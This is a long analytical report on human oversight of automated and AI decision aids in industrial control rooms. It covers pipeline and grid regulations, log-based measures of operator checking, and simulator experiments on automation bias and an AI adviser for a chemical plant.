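PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) turned several of NTSB's recommendations into law. Section 195.446 of the federal pipeline regulations covers pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids. It requires a company to define in writing what its operators may and must do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and to schedule enough time off for them to get eight hours of continuous sleep. Every month the company must list the safety-related points that gave false alarms or had their alarms disabled. Training must include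 a simulator or a tabletop exercise in recognising abnormal conditions. In 2017 PHMSA added team exercises, which NTSB had called for after the Marshall spill.

At least once a year, the company must review how much activity it directs to each operator, to ensure that they have time to analyse alarms and respond. This requirement comes closer than the others to meaningful oversight, because lack of time is one of the most common reasons checking fails and a company can measure it. But an annual review could easily miss a night like the one at Toledo, where the console had been quiet earlier in the year.

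Inspectors check compliance by asking questions and reviewing documents. According to PHMSA's inspection questions, someone who watches a pipeline on screen but phones a colleague to move the valve still counts as an operator under the rule. Inspectors using a South Dakota Public Utilities Commission form ask operators when they seek help from a supervisor, for example over unusual or nuisance alarms, and how the supervisor tells them to handle these. They then mark the answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

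These questions might have exposed the confusion at Marshall over whether the analyst or the operator decided if an alarm was valid. But operators can only say what they think they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Those at San Pedro Bay had a written procedure requiring them to shut down, and could probably have described it to an inspector.

### Guidance for AI in plants and on the grid

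The guidance on AI in industrial plants that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is voluntary. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. In the trade article *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, Marcus Fowler of the security firm Darktrace Federal welcomes the guidance's focus on safe operating bounds, which can reveal when a model has drifted. Another commentator in the article argues that attackers will exploit AI systems however well companies follow the principles. Both comments are mainly about security, but a model can also drift without an attack, and the bounds would then help only if the drift took the model outside them.

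The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the power grid, but its white paper on machine learning in real-time operations creates no duties. One of the standards, TOP-010, addresses the 2003 failure at FirstEnergy by requiring companies that operate transmission lines to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails.

An inspector can test that monitor by stopping the alarm software on a backup system and waiting for the message. It is harder to test whether an operator would have suspected, without the message, that the lack of alarms meant the software had failed.

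### What an inspector can check

The same difficulty affects most duties in these rules. The table compares the evidence that would satisfy an inspector with evidence that the duty achieves its purpose.

| Duty | What an inspector can check | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Operators may stop the line (pipeline rule) | The written procedure | Their decisions in unannounced drills, some with a leak and some without |
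| Monthly review of false and disabled alarms (pipeline rule) | The signed review | Fewer false alarms without slower detection |
| Simulator or tabletop training (pipeline rule) | Attendance records | Correct decisions on a mix of real and false leaks |
| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Training material and warnings | Operators reject wrong advice more often than right advice |
| Power to override (AI Act) | A working stop button | Operators use it in time when the system is wrong |

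Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly ambitious levels. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person also detects the system's errors. At the third, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to accept good outputs and reject bad ones. A stop button and a trained operator might be enough for the first level. The evidence in the table's last column is about the second and third.

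Putting operators' duties in writing still matters, because an operator without clear authority may hesitate. If the operators at Yokkaichi had had a written right to stop the AI, they might not have phoned to ask, though the right would not have helped them judge whether stopping was a good idea.

### What people in control rooms report

HSE commissioned an early survey of how chemical and power plants managed their alarms. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) stresses how much a plant's safety depends on the alarm system working well, as does their *Alarming performance* (1998). According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the full survey report, which HSE published in 1998, concluded that the alarm problems at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery were widespread in industry and preventable. At Milford Haven, most of the 2,040 alarms had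 "high" priority, including many that were only for information, so the label did little to help operators decide what to do first.

After investigating that accident, HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. This is stricter than the AI Act, because companies that follow it need a safeguard that works even when human oversight fails.

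Bransby and Jenkinson also produced a questionnaire in which operators rate how useful their alarms are. It later became part of the main British guide to alarm systems. The answers can be combined into a single score, using weights that the two engineers admitted were fairly arbitrary. A low score is a good reason to look for nuisance alarms, but a high score is harder to interpret, because operators cannot rate an alarm that should have sounded and didn't, and they may never find out that one they dismissed was real.

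McCallum and Richard (2008), in *Liquid Pipeline Operator's Control Room Human Factors Risk Assessment and Management Guide*, drew on more than 200 pipeline operators and supervisors. Their method covers 138 working conditions, from poor lighting and fatigue to automation. Operators rate how often they encounter each condition, and in a second exercise each condition is rated on how likely it is to contribute to an incident. The company combines the two ratings to decide what to investigate first. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the ranking is based on opinions. McCallum and Richard concede that the industry's incident reports could not support an accurate estimate of how much operators' actions contribute to accidents, so there was little to check those opinions against.

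Watching operators at the console can show more of how they reason than a questionnaire, which might miss that they don't understand why a controller moved a valve. Around 2000, Stephanie Guerlain and Greg Jamieson studied refinery operators who worked with model predictive control, then helped design a display to make the controller's behaviour easier to follow. But an observer who visits for a few days will see few controller errors, so they can learn little about how often operators catch them.

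Researchers who interview practitioners about AI have mostly asked why companies don't use it. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who work on protecting control systems. An earlier summary of the project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), describes them as engineers, vendors, consultants and others who deal with alarms. Most of them do not work at an operator's console, although the 2025 paper's subtitle refers to the operators' perspective.

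Participants in the study by Fung and colleagues often struggled with the steps after an alarm, especially diagnosis. They also described obstacles to using AI, including limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology. The researchers therefore recommend building tools for diagnosis and letting practitioners try them in pilot projects.

Fung and colleagues tested eight methods for diagnosing which sensor or device an attacker had tampered with, using more than 200 attacks on a simulated chemical plant. The methods generally performed well, and a combination did better than any single one. But they were less accurate early in an attack, when there is still time to prevent damage, and on devices that are either on or off, such as many pumps.

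Nunes, Kayan and colleagues likewise interviewed security experts for *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, aiming to make plants more likely to deploy machine-learning defences. These studies are useful to anyone introducing such a tool, but trust is the wrong measure for oversight because it can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the system's accuracy. Bye points out that people may trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

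### What a log records

Control systems routinely record much of what operators do. A typical event log has the time of each alarm and acknowledgement, each change an operator makes to a setpoint or valve, and each switch between automatic and manual control. A separate database, called the historian, stores the plant's readings. An engineer can use both to reconstruct what the operator could see at a given moment and what they did next.

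Companies can use logs to correct operators' mistaken beliefs. Before the San Pedro Bay spill, the company could have compared its alarm records, as the NTSB did afterwards, and told its operators that leak alarms were not correlated with communication losses.

Logs record operators' actions but not their reasons, so a rejected recommendation looks the same whether the operator spotted an error or was too busy to deal with it. They also omit cases where an operator looked carefully at a screen and rightly decided to do nothing. An operator can also overrule a predictive controller without switching it off, by narrowing its limits. If the controller may move a valve between 20 and 80 per cent, and the operator changes those limits to 40 and 41, the valve is nearly fixed. The log will still show the controller as switched on all day, so anyone reading it must also check the limits to detect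 the override.

The override rate for a closed-loop system depends heavily on whether it is measured by decisions or by time. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days. If operators switch it off six times, for four hours each, they have overridden it once per 1,440 decisions, or 0.07 per cent, but for 3.3 per cent of the month. Some of those hours may have been planned maintenance, which involves no judgment about the controller.

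Published analyses of such logs are rare outside accident investigations, probably for several reasons. Practitioners told Fung and colleagues that limited data collection was an obstacle, and even a good historian can have gaps, like the missing level readings at Toledo. Judging old decisions takes experienced engineers' time. Operators may fear that managers will use the results against them, and managers may fear that the results will be used against them in court. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects single outputs in real time from those who study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and change it. Analysing logs is work for the second group, and many companies may not have assigned it to anyone.

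### One log, three control rooms

Suppose a system in advisory mode recommends 20 setpoint changes a day. After 30 days the log has 600 entries, with these invented totals:

| Operator's response | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted as given | 486 |
| Accepted with a different value | 42 |
| Rejected | 36 |
| Expired without an answer | 36 |

Operators accepted 486 of 600 recommendations unchanged, or 81 per cent. The acceptance rate rises to 88 per cent if it includes recommendations they modified, and to 94 per cent if it also excludes those that expired. A vendor could therefore report the highest rate to show that operators liked the system, or a company the lowest to show that its operators thought for themselves.

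Under the strictest definition, a recommendation counts as rejected unless the operator carried it out as given. By that definition, operators rejected 114 of the 600 recommendations, or 19 per cent. If engineers reviewed the whole log and found that 30 recommendations were wrong, the same totals could have come from three very different control rooms.

| Control room (illustrative) | Acceptance rate | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Gap |
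|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 90 of 570 (16%) | 64 points |
| B | 81% | 6 of 30 (20%) | 108 of 570 (19%) | 1 point |
| C | 81% | 0 of 30 (0%) | 114 of 570 (20%) | −20 points |

No count of acceptances could have distinguished the operators in A, B and C. Those in A exercise judgment, those in B do no better than if they rejected recommendations at random, and those in C reject only good recommendations.

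A short formula explains why. Let r be the share of all recommendations that operators reject and q the share that are wrong. As in the first section, H is the share of wrong outputs rejected and F the share of right ones. Then

r = qH + (1 − q)F

If operators reject 19 per cent of all advice (r) and 5 per cent of advice is wrong (q), the share of right advice they reject (F) must lie between 14.7 and 20 per cent, but the share of wrong advice they reject (H) could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. When errors are rare, the rejection rate is therefore a fairly good estimate of how often operators reject right advice, but it is almost useless for estimating how often they catch wrong advice, which is what oversight depends on.

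The log can still expose oversight that is failing. Operators cannot have rejected more wrong recommendations than they rejected in total, so

H ≤ r/q

If operators reject only 1 per cent of recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. A company with a rough estimate of its system's error rate could compare the two rates in an afternoon, without judging individual recommendations. If operators reject more than 5 per cent, the comparison is inconclusive.

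### Judging the recommendations

Further analysis requires someone to judge which recommendations were wrong. Reviewers should see the plant data that were available at the time, but not the operator's response, which could influence them. They should decide in advance what counts as wrong, for example a setpoint that would have taken the process past a limit within an hour.

Acceptances are tedious to review because nearly all of them are correct, but they contain all the errors that operators miss. Engineers who save time by reviewing every rejection but only a sample of the acceptances can therefore overestimate how many errors operators catch. In control room A, 6 of the 486 accepted recommendations were wrong. If the engineers check a random 100 of those 486, there is about a 25 per cent chance that they will find none of the six and conclude that the operators catch every error. If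 they find one, they will estimate the catch rate at 83 per cent, and if they find three, at 62 per cent.

More data also make the estimate more precise. Even if engineers judge all 600 entries correctly, catching 24 of 30 wrong recommendations is compatible with a true catch rate of about 63 to 90 per cent. Six months of logs, the minimum the AI Act will require companies to keep, would contain about 180 wrong recommendations if they continued to occur at the same rate. That would narrow the range to about 74 to 85 per cent, provided neither the system nor the operators changed during that time.

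Maintenance records could provide some of the answers with little extra work. If a flow meter was accurate on the 1st and a technician finds on the 20th that it has been reading 5 per cent too high, the recommendations that relied on it in between are suspect. Engineers could check whether operators rejected those recommendations more often than the rest. This would cover only errors caused by bad instruments, but operators have some chance of noticing these.

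A company could also insert errors of its own. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", having a language model give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they have to stay alert. This would also solve the problem of judging the advice, because the company would know which of it was bad. In a running plant, the company would need a reliable way to block any inserted bad advice that an operator accepted.

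However, inserting errors would change the checking habits being measured. Inserting one a day would double the number of wrong recommendations in the example, from 30 to 60 a month, and operators who knew about the insertions would have twice as much reason to check. Inserting one a week would disturb their habits much less, but the company would need about seven months to collect 30 results.

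## Experiments on whether operators check automated advice

Experimenters can give 30 people one wrong recommendation each on a simulator, and collect in days data that would take a company months to collect in a running plant. Psychologists in Berlin ran experiments of this kind with engineering students, and the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 5 to 74 per cent. Researchers in Turin and Dublin ran a larger experiment with an AI adviser on a simulated chemical plant. They measured speed, workload and awareness, but their results provide little evidence about checking because they did not deliberately make the adviser give bad advice.

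### A simulated cabin and a fallible aid

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a program that simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. The operator's work resembles that in an industrial plant. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits, and the operator steps in when a valve sticks, a pipe leaks or a sensor fails.

A red alarm then lights up, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The operator sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds to carry out. If the order was for the wrong fault, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep the cabin stable by hand until the right repair is done.

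The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flows and graphs of recent readings. These stay hidden until the operator clicks on them and disappear after ten seconds, so every check leaves a record. The experimenters had worked out which steps were needed to confirm each diagnosis, from two readings for the simplest faults to two readings and two test adjustments to the system for the hardest. They measured checking mainly by the share of these steps that a participant completed before sending the repair order.

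Participants also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work, as in the attention theory of complacency. The experimenters told all participants that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

### How many followed the wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments. In one, 56 engineering students were split into four groups of 14, one of which worked without an aid. Each of the other three had a different aid: one that gave only a diagnosis, one that also listed what to do, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. All three aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong.

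Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only 1 of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so most of the 18 could probably have found the right answer if the aid had given no diagnosis.

The students still did well on the two-rate test. They rejected the wrong diagnosis 57 per cent of the time and almost never rejected a right one, so the two rates differed by well over 50 points. The aid also helped them overall. They diagnosed about 91 per cent of the ordinary faults correctly without it and nearly all of them with it. If these rates held, the aid would reduce total misdiagnoses as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five, and here it was wrong once in 19. That calculation treats every misdiagnosis as equally harmful, which would be a poor assumption in a refinery.

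The other experiment had 88 students in four groups of 22, all using the aid that carried out repairs. Half saw the aid make a mistake on the first fault. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The other half had the same runs of correct diagnoses without the early mistake. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the same experiment, so it counts only once.

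The table also includes an experiment from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey. The experiment started with 24 students and excluded one for not following instructions. The last column gives the range in which the true share probably lies, given the number of students.

| Students | What the aid had done before the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | Probable range |
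|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (Bahner and colleagues) | 11 correct diagnoses and 2 missed alarms | 17 (74%) | 54–87% |
| 42 (Manzey and colleagues) | 18 correct diagnoses | 18 (43%) | 29–58% |
| 44 (Manzey and colleagues) | 5 or 20 correct diagnoses | 9 (20%) | 11–35% |
| 44 (Manzey and colleagues) | 1 wrong diagnosis, then 5 or 20 correct ones | 2 (5%) | 1–15% |

Manzey and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by the group in which 21 per cent followed a wrong diagnosis. Nobody has isolated why these figures vary so widely. Practice may be part of the reason, since the 88 students had to pass a 45-minute test on the simulator the day after their training, while those in the Bahner experiment had only one practice session. No single figure can be taken as the rate at which people follow bad advice.

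### Missed alarms teach people about alarms

Bahner and colleagues tested whether seeing one kind of failure makes people more careful about another. For one group, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure that the students noticed. They told the other group only that the aid might fail, and it worked perfectly throughout that group's training. In the 100-minute test, which had 14 faults, the aid missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

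| | Missed alarms in training | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Experience with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors, while a warning alone had little effect. Students who had already encountered missed alarms kept looking at the cabin when the aid was silent, and most of them found the first fault it missed. The other group seemed to catch up after one missed alarm during the test, though each group had only a dozen people. In a plant, that first missed alarm could lead to an accident.

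It made no difference to commission errors. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. By the last fault, every student had worked with an aid that missed two of the previous four, and 74 per cent still accepted its wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which training had a similarly specific effect. The aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training, and they later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the cabin more often when there was no alarm.

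Bahner and colleagues consider this a good sign, because people should be able to trust one function of a system and doubt another. That is reasonable if the functions fail for different reasons, but in a plant they often share data. A stuck pressure sensor could prevent an alarm and also cause a wrong diagnosis, so an operator who has just noticed a missed alarm has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Training would have to explain that connection as well as include examples of each kind of failure.

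### Looking at the evidence and following the aid anyway

Incomplete checking could explain most of the commission errors in the Bahner experiment, where about 80 per cent of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings. The students who caught the error had also checked earlier faults more carefully, opening 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for the others.

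The idea that people follow wrong advice because they don't check it fits the later experiments much less well. In the 56-person experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. The main difference was that students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had for correct diagnoses, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

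In the 88-person experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the student answered questions about what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low.
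- One had opened them all, remembered that they contradicted the aid, and could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". People keep checking but stop paying attention to the results. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but it comes from four people and a memory test. A student who had just accepted a diagnosis that implied a normal nitrogen flow might have inferred the flow from the diagnosis when asked about it. The students who rejected the diagnosis had more reason to remember the reading that showed it was wrong. However, the unhurried look in the other experiment supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on recall.

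These four students don't fit the distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw between ignoring accessible evidence and overriding it, because they opened the evidence without taking it in. An auditor who used a control-room log to count the screens each operator opened before accepting a recommendation would wrongly conclude that people like them had checked the evidence. Asking operators to enter the reading that supports their decision would be a better check, though not foolproof, as Bainbridge warned about logbooks.

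### One failure and many successes

Students in the 88-person experiment also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Among those who saw no early mistake, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply to slightly below its starting level when the aid failed at the end. Among those who saw a mistake at the start, trust fell immediately and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

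It may look irrational to let one failure outweigh so many successes, but some of this is sound statistics. A simple way to estimate an unknown error rate, Laplace's rule of succession, is

estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) / (outputs seen + 2)

An error in a system that rarely makes them is more informative than another correct diagnosis. After 20 correct diagnoses and no errors, the estimated error rate is 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. Another correct diagnosis lowers it only to 4.3 per cent, but an error raises it to 8.7 per cent, and it then takes 21 correct diagnoses in a row to bring it back to 4.5 per cent.

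Students who had seen the early mistake opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings over the next two hours, compared with 92 per cent for those who had not, and the difference did not shrink as the first group's trust recovered. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, extra vigilance seemed to disappear after a single correct task. The checks in Berlin were short, and the students had practised them for hours, which may have made the habit easier to keep up.

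Checking differed by five percentage points, and errors differed by much more, 2 of 44 against 9 of 44. But Manzey and colleagues do not report how often these students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't rule out that general suspicion accounts for some of the improvement.

More successes did not make students more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Among those with no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed it after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20. The theory of complacency predicts an increase, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence against it, and 20 diagnoses is a short run for a plant.

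### When the aid also carries out the repair

Comparing the three aids in the 56-person experiment gives a rough idea of how checking changes as a system moves from advice towards closed-loop control, although even the most automated aid waited for the student to confirm.

The students whose aid carried out the repair accepted its diagnosis after 21 seconds on average. The other two groups took about 28 seconds, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis. The faster group checked simple faults as thoroughly as the other groups did. For the hardest faults, they opened the readings but tended to skip the test adjustments that would have shown which of two possible faults was present.

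This did not make them more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Five of the 14 did so, compared with six and seven in the other groups, though with so few people the experiment could have missed even a sizeable difference. In the last block, all the students had to manage without an aid. The other two groups had become much better at keeping the oxygen within its limits by hand since the first block, but this group had become slightly worse. Letting the aid do the work for three blocks had deprived them of practice, much as Bainbridge predicted for operators.

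Manzey and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which students, perhaps surprisingly, checked more with an aid that acts by itself unless someone vetoes it. That aid always waited for a fixed time before acting, so the students could not save time by confirming quickly. A compulsory pause might therefore be worth testing in plants where a few seconds' delay does no harm.

### An AI adviser for a formaldehyde plant

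The Turin–Dublin experiment used a more realistic plant and a more sophisticated adviser. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering master's students, with some staff, and their average age was 25. They worked on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and analysed data from 87 participants.

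| Group | Analysed | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| 2 | 23 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | 21 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | 21 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Each group had one more form of support than the one before, so comparing neighbouring groups shows the effect of each addition. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) and *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compare people with and without the adviser. They report 48 and 47 participants respectively, but they describe parts of the same experiment, so neither independently confirms the other.

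All participants faced three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. They had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power until the backup took over, or the falling pressure could make the tank implode. The third was a cooling failure that only a field worker could repair. Participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flooded the screen.

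The adviser combines two methods. The main one is an influence diagram, a network that links measurements, possible faults, actions and consequences by probabilities. The researchers built most of it from the physical equations of the plant. It looks for faults by testing whether the current readings belong together:

conflict = ln( P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … / P(all the readings together) )

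Suppose the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 95 per cent of the time and the flow is low 5 per cent of the time. The two would coincide 4.75 per cent of the time if they were unrelated. If they actually coincide only 1 per cent of the time, the conflict is ln(4.75 / 1), or about 1.6. A positive value means that something is odd. The adviser then adds each possible fault in turn, and a fault that makes the conflict negative becomes the diagnosis.

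Next, the adviser forecasts the plant's state minute by minute for the next ten minutes and chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so a 1 per cent chance of one would add about $10,000 to a setting's expected cost.

The diagram works with ranges, so its advice is imprecise. In the first scenario, it recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then proposed an exact value, 5.6. The adviser uses the controller's value only if it falls inside the range, and otherwise shows the operator the range alone. This check limits the damage the controller can do, but it does not help if the diagram identifies the wrong fault and therefore gives the wrong range.

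### Faster, but less aware

The adviser's clearest effect was on speed. The table shows Mietkiewicz and colleagues' figures for the average time participants took to switch the affected control to manual after the fault began.

| Scenario | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
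| Reactor cooling fails | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

The first two differences are far too large to be chance, but the third could be, because individuals varied so much. Participants with the adviser also had fewer alarms in the first two scenarios, since they often dealt with the fault before it triggered any, and the tank was in a safer condition at the end of the second scenario.

The share of participants who failed did not differ clearly between those with and without the adviser in any scenario. In the hardest scenario, those with the adviser kept the reactor under control for less time, an average of 680 seconds out of 1,080 compared with 788 for those without it. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. Amazu and colleagues also looked for behaviour that predicted failure. Reaction time, which the adviser improved most, did not help predict failure in either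 of their two statistical models.

To measure situation awareness, the researchers interrupted participants during each scenario with questions about the state of the plant and what would happen next. Those with the adviser did clearly worse, especially on questions about monitoring and intervention. Participants also rated their own awareness after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ between the groups, so those with the adviser apparently did not realise that they knew less about the plant. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that awareness increased, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

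If working operators are similar, a company could not detect the loss by asking them how well they understand the process. Self-ratings did help Amazu and colleagues predict which participants had failed, but participants gave those ratings after the scenario, when someone whose reactor had just overheated would be unlikely to report excellent awareness.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in their abstract that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The difference in overall workload score had a p-value of 0.59, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 59 per cent of the time if the adviser had no effect. Of the six scales behind the score, only frustration was clearly lower with the adviser (p = 0.04 or 0.02, depending on the test). If the six scales were independent and the adviser had no effect, there would still be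 a 26 per cent chance of at least one looking significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Heart rates were somewhat lower with the adviser, but this result was borderline. It seems fair to conclude that the adviser made the work less frustrating, but not that it made the work lighter. Two of the researchers also worked for Hugin Expert, whose software they used to build the diagram.

### Alarm priorities in the hardest scenario

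Comparing the first two groups shows that prioritising alarms hardly mattered in the easier scenarios, where there were few alarms to sort. In the cooling failure, fewer participants in the group with prioritised alarms let the reactor overheat (p = 0.03), and the group kept it under control for longer. They also acknowledged and silenced more alarms. But their cooling settings were less accurate, measured by their distance from the middle of the range in the written procedure.

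Amazu and colleagues define the time in this scenario as how long the participant kept the reactor stable, so a longer time is better, although they describe it as a slower response. Accuracy is therefore the only result against prioritising. The benefit seems more important than the inaccurate settings, because the purpose of the exercise was to keep the reactor from overheating.

Moving the procedures from paper to the screen had a much smaller effect. Of the 31 comparisons between the second and third groups, three were statistically significant, and one or two would be expected by chance. Seven comparisons between the first and second groups were significant.

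The two statistical models disagree about how the AI group did in the hardest scenario:

| Estimated chance of success, cooling failure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in the Bayesian network and first in the regression. In groups of about 21, one person accounts for about five percentage points. The group without prioritised alarms ranks last in both models, as in the direct comparison, but the models' results don't establish whether the adviser helped or hurt during an alarm flood.

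### Was the adviser ever wrong?

When the nitrogen supply failed, the adviser could not at first distinguish a fault in the supply from a fault in the supply's automatic control, and it diagnosed a control fault. It corrected the diagnosis about ten seconds later, when a second check showed that the flow was still low. In the cooling failure, it first recommended adjusting the water flow by hand. When that did not work, it instructed the participant to call the supervisor.

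These mistakes don't test whether people check advice, because the adviser corrected them itself and someone who obeyed every instruction without thinking would have ended up doing the right thing. Neither Amazu and colleagues nor Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe any deliberately wrong advice or report how often participants rejected a recommendation. Participants who checked the advice could have produced the same results as participants who accepted all of it, so the share of wrong advice they would have caught is unknown.

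The drop in awareness is a reason to worry about that share, because people who know less about the plant have less to compare advice with. But awareness may also have dropped because participants sensibly decided not to study a problem that the adviser was already solving. Adding a scenario in which the adviser confidently named the wrong valve would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether the participants who answered the questions badly were the ones who followed the wrong advice.

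### Students, short sessions and frequent faults

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, which is common in the field. Abbas and colleagues cite a test of a decision aid for nuclear operators that used 32 graduate students, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no real experience as control-room operators.

Testing students instead of operators could bias the results in either direction. An experienced operator might notice at once that a diagnosis makes no sense for that unit on that day, which a student with a few hours' training could not do. But the Berlin students had just learned which readings to check and had passed a test on them. An operator who last saw a particular fault in a training course three years ago may be worse prepared.

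The evidence on professionals that Manzey and colleagues cite comes from aviation. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Correct advice from an automated aid improved their decisions, but when the aid was wrong, they did worse than pilots without one, mostly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. In a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, pilots looked at the display showing the automation's mode and still got the mode wrong. In a more encouraging 2008 study by Schriver and others, expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant instruments when something had failed, and those who did so made better decisions.

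Professional experience therefore seems to help people notice a failure, but experienced people can still follow bad advice or look at information without taking it in, which fits the review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The rates could be quite different in a control room, because pilots can feel an aircraft move, while a console operator usually has only the screen.

The short sessions are probably a bigger problem than the students. In Berlin, a fault occurred about every six or seven minutes, and the aid's first wrong diagnosis came after at most 20 correct ones. A plant's system that made 20 recommendations a day and was wrong once in 1,000 would average about seven weeks between mistakes. The experiments provide no direct evidence of what people do after seven weeks. For the same reason, Manzey and colleagues think their results on lost skills may underestimate the effect in real workplaces.

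The frequent errors also gave the students more reason to check than operators have with a reliable system. Students in the later Berlin experiments opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings, which was sensible by the standard of Lijo's model, given how unreliable the aid was.

The experimenters also warned participants about errors beforehand, recorded every click, and put nobody under pressure to keep a plant running. An operator who has a production target, a tired colleague and a long history of good advice from the system has more reasons to accept its next recommendation. The Berlin results are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often working operators follow a wrong diagnosis, although operators' experience could partly offset this.

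The comparisons between groups should carry over better than the percentages, since both groups worked under the same artificial conditions. A company could reasonably use the comparisons to design simulator training in which operators encounter both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. It would still have to test how many wrong recommendations its own operators catch, and repeat the test months later, because the longest follow-up in Berlin was about two hours.

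## Experiments on alarm and display design

If operators miss wrong outputs, a company can change their training or the alarms and screens they use. Researchers have tested several alarm and screen changes on professional operators, sometimes with large effects. In one experiment, refinery operators noticed 29 per cent of process changes on a redesigned overview screen and 12 per cent on a conventional one. There is much less evidence on designs made specifically for machine-learning advice, and most of it comes from other fields.

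### When an alarm is justified

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Companies apply this definition in a review called rationalisation, in which a team decides which possible alarms to keep and writes down the reason for each. The American engineering institute AIChE says operators respond most dependably if they believe every alarm is valid and needs a response.

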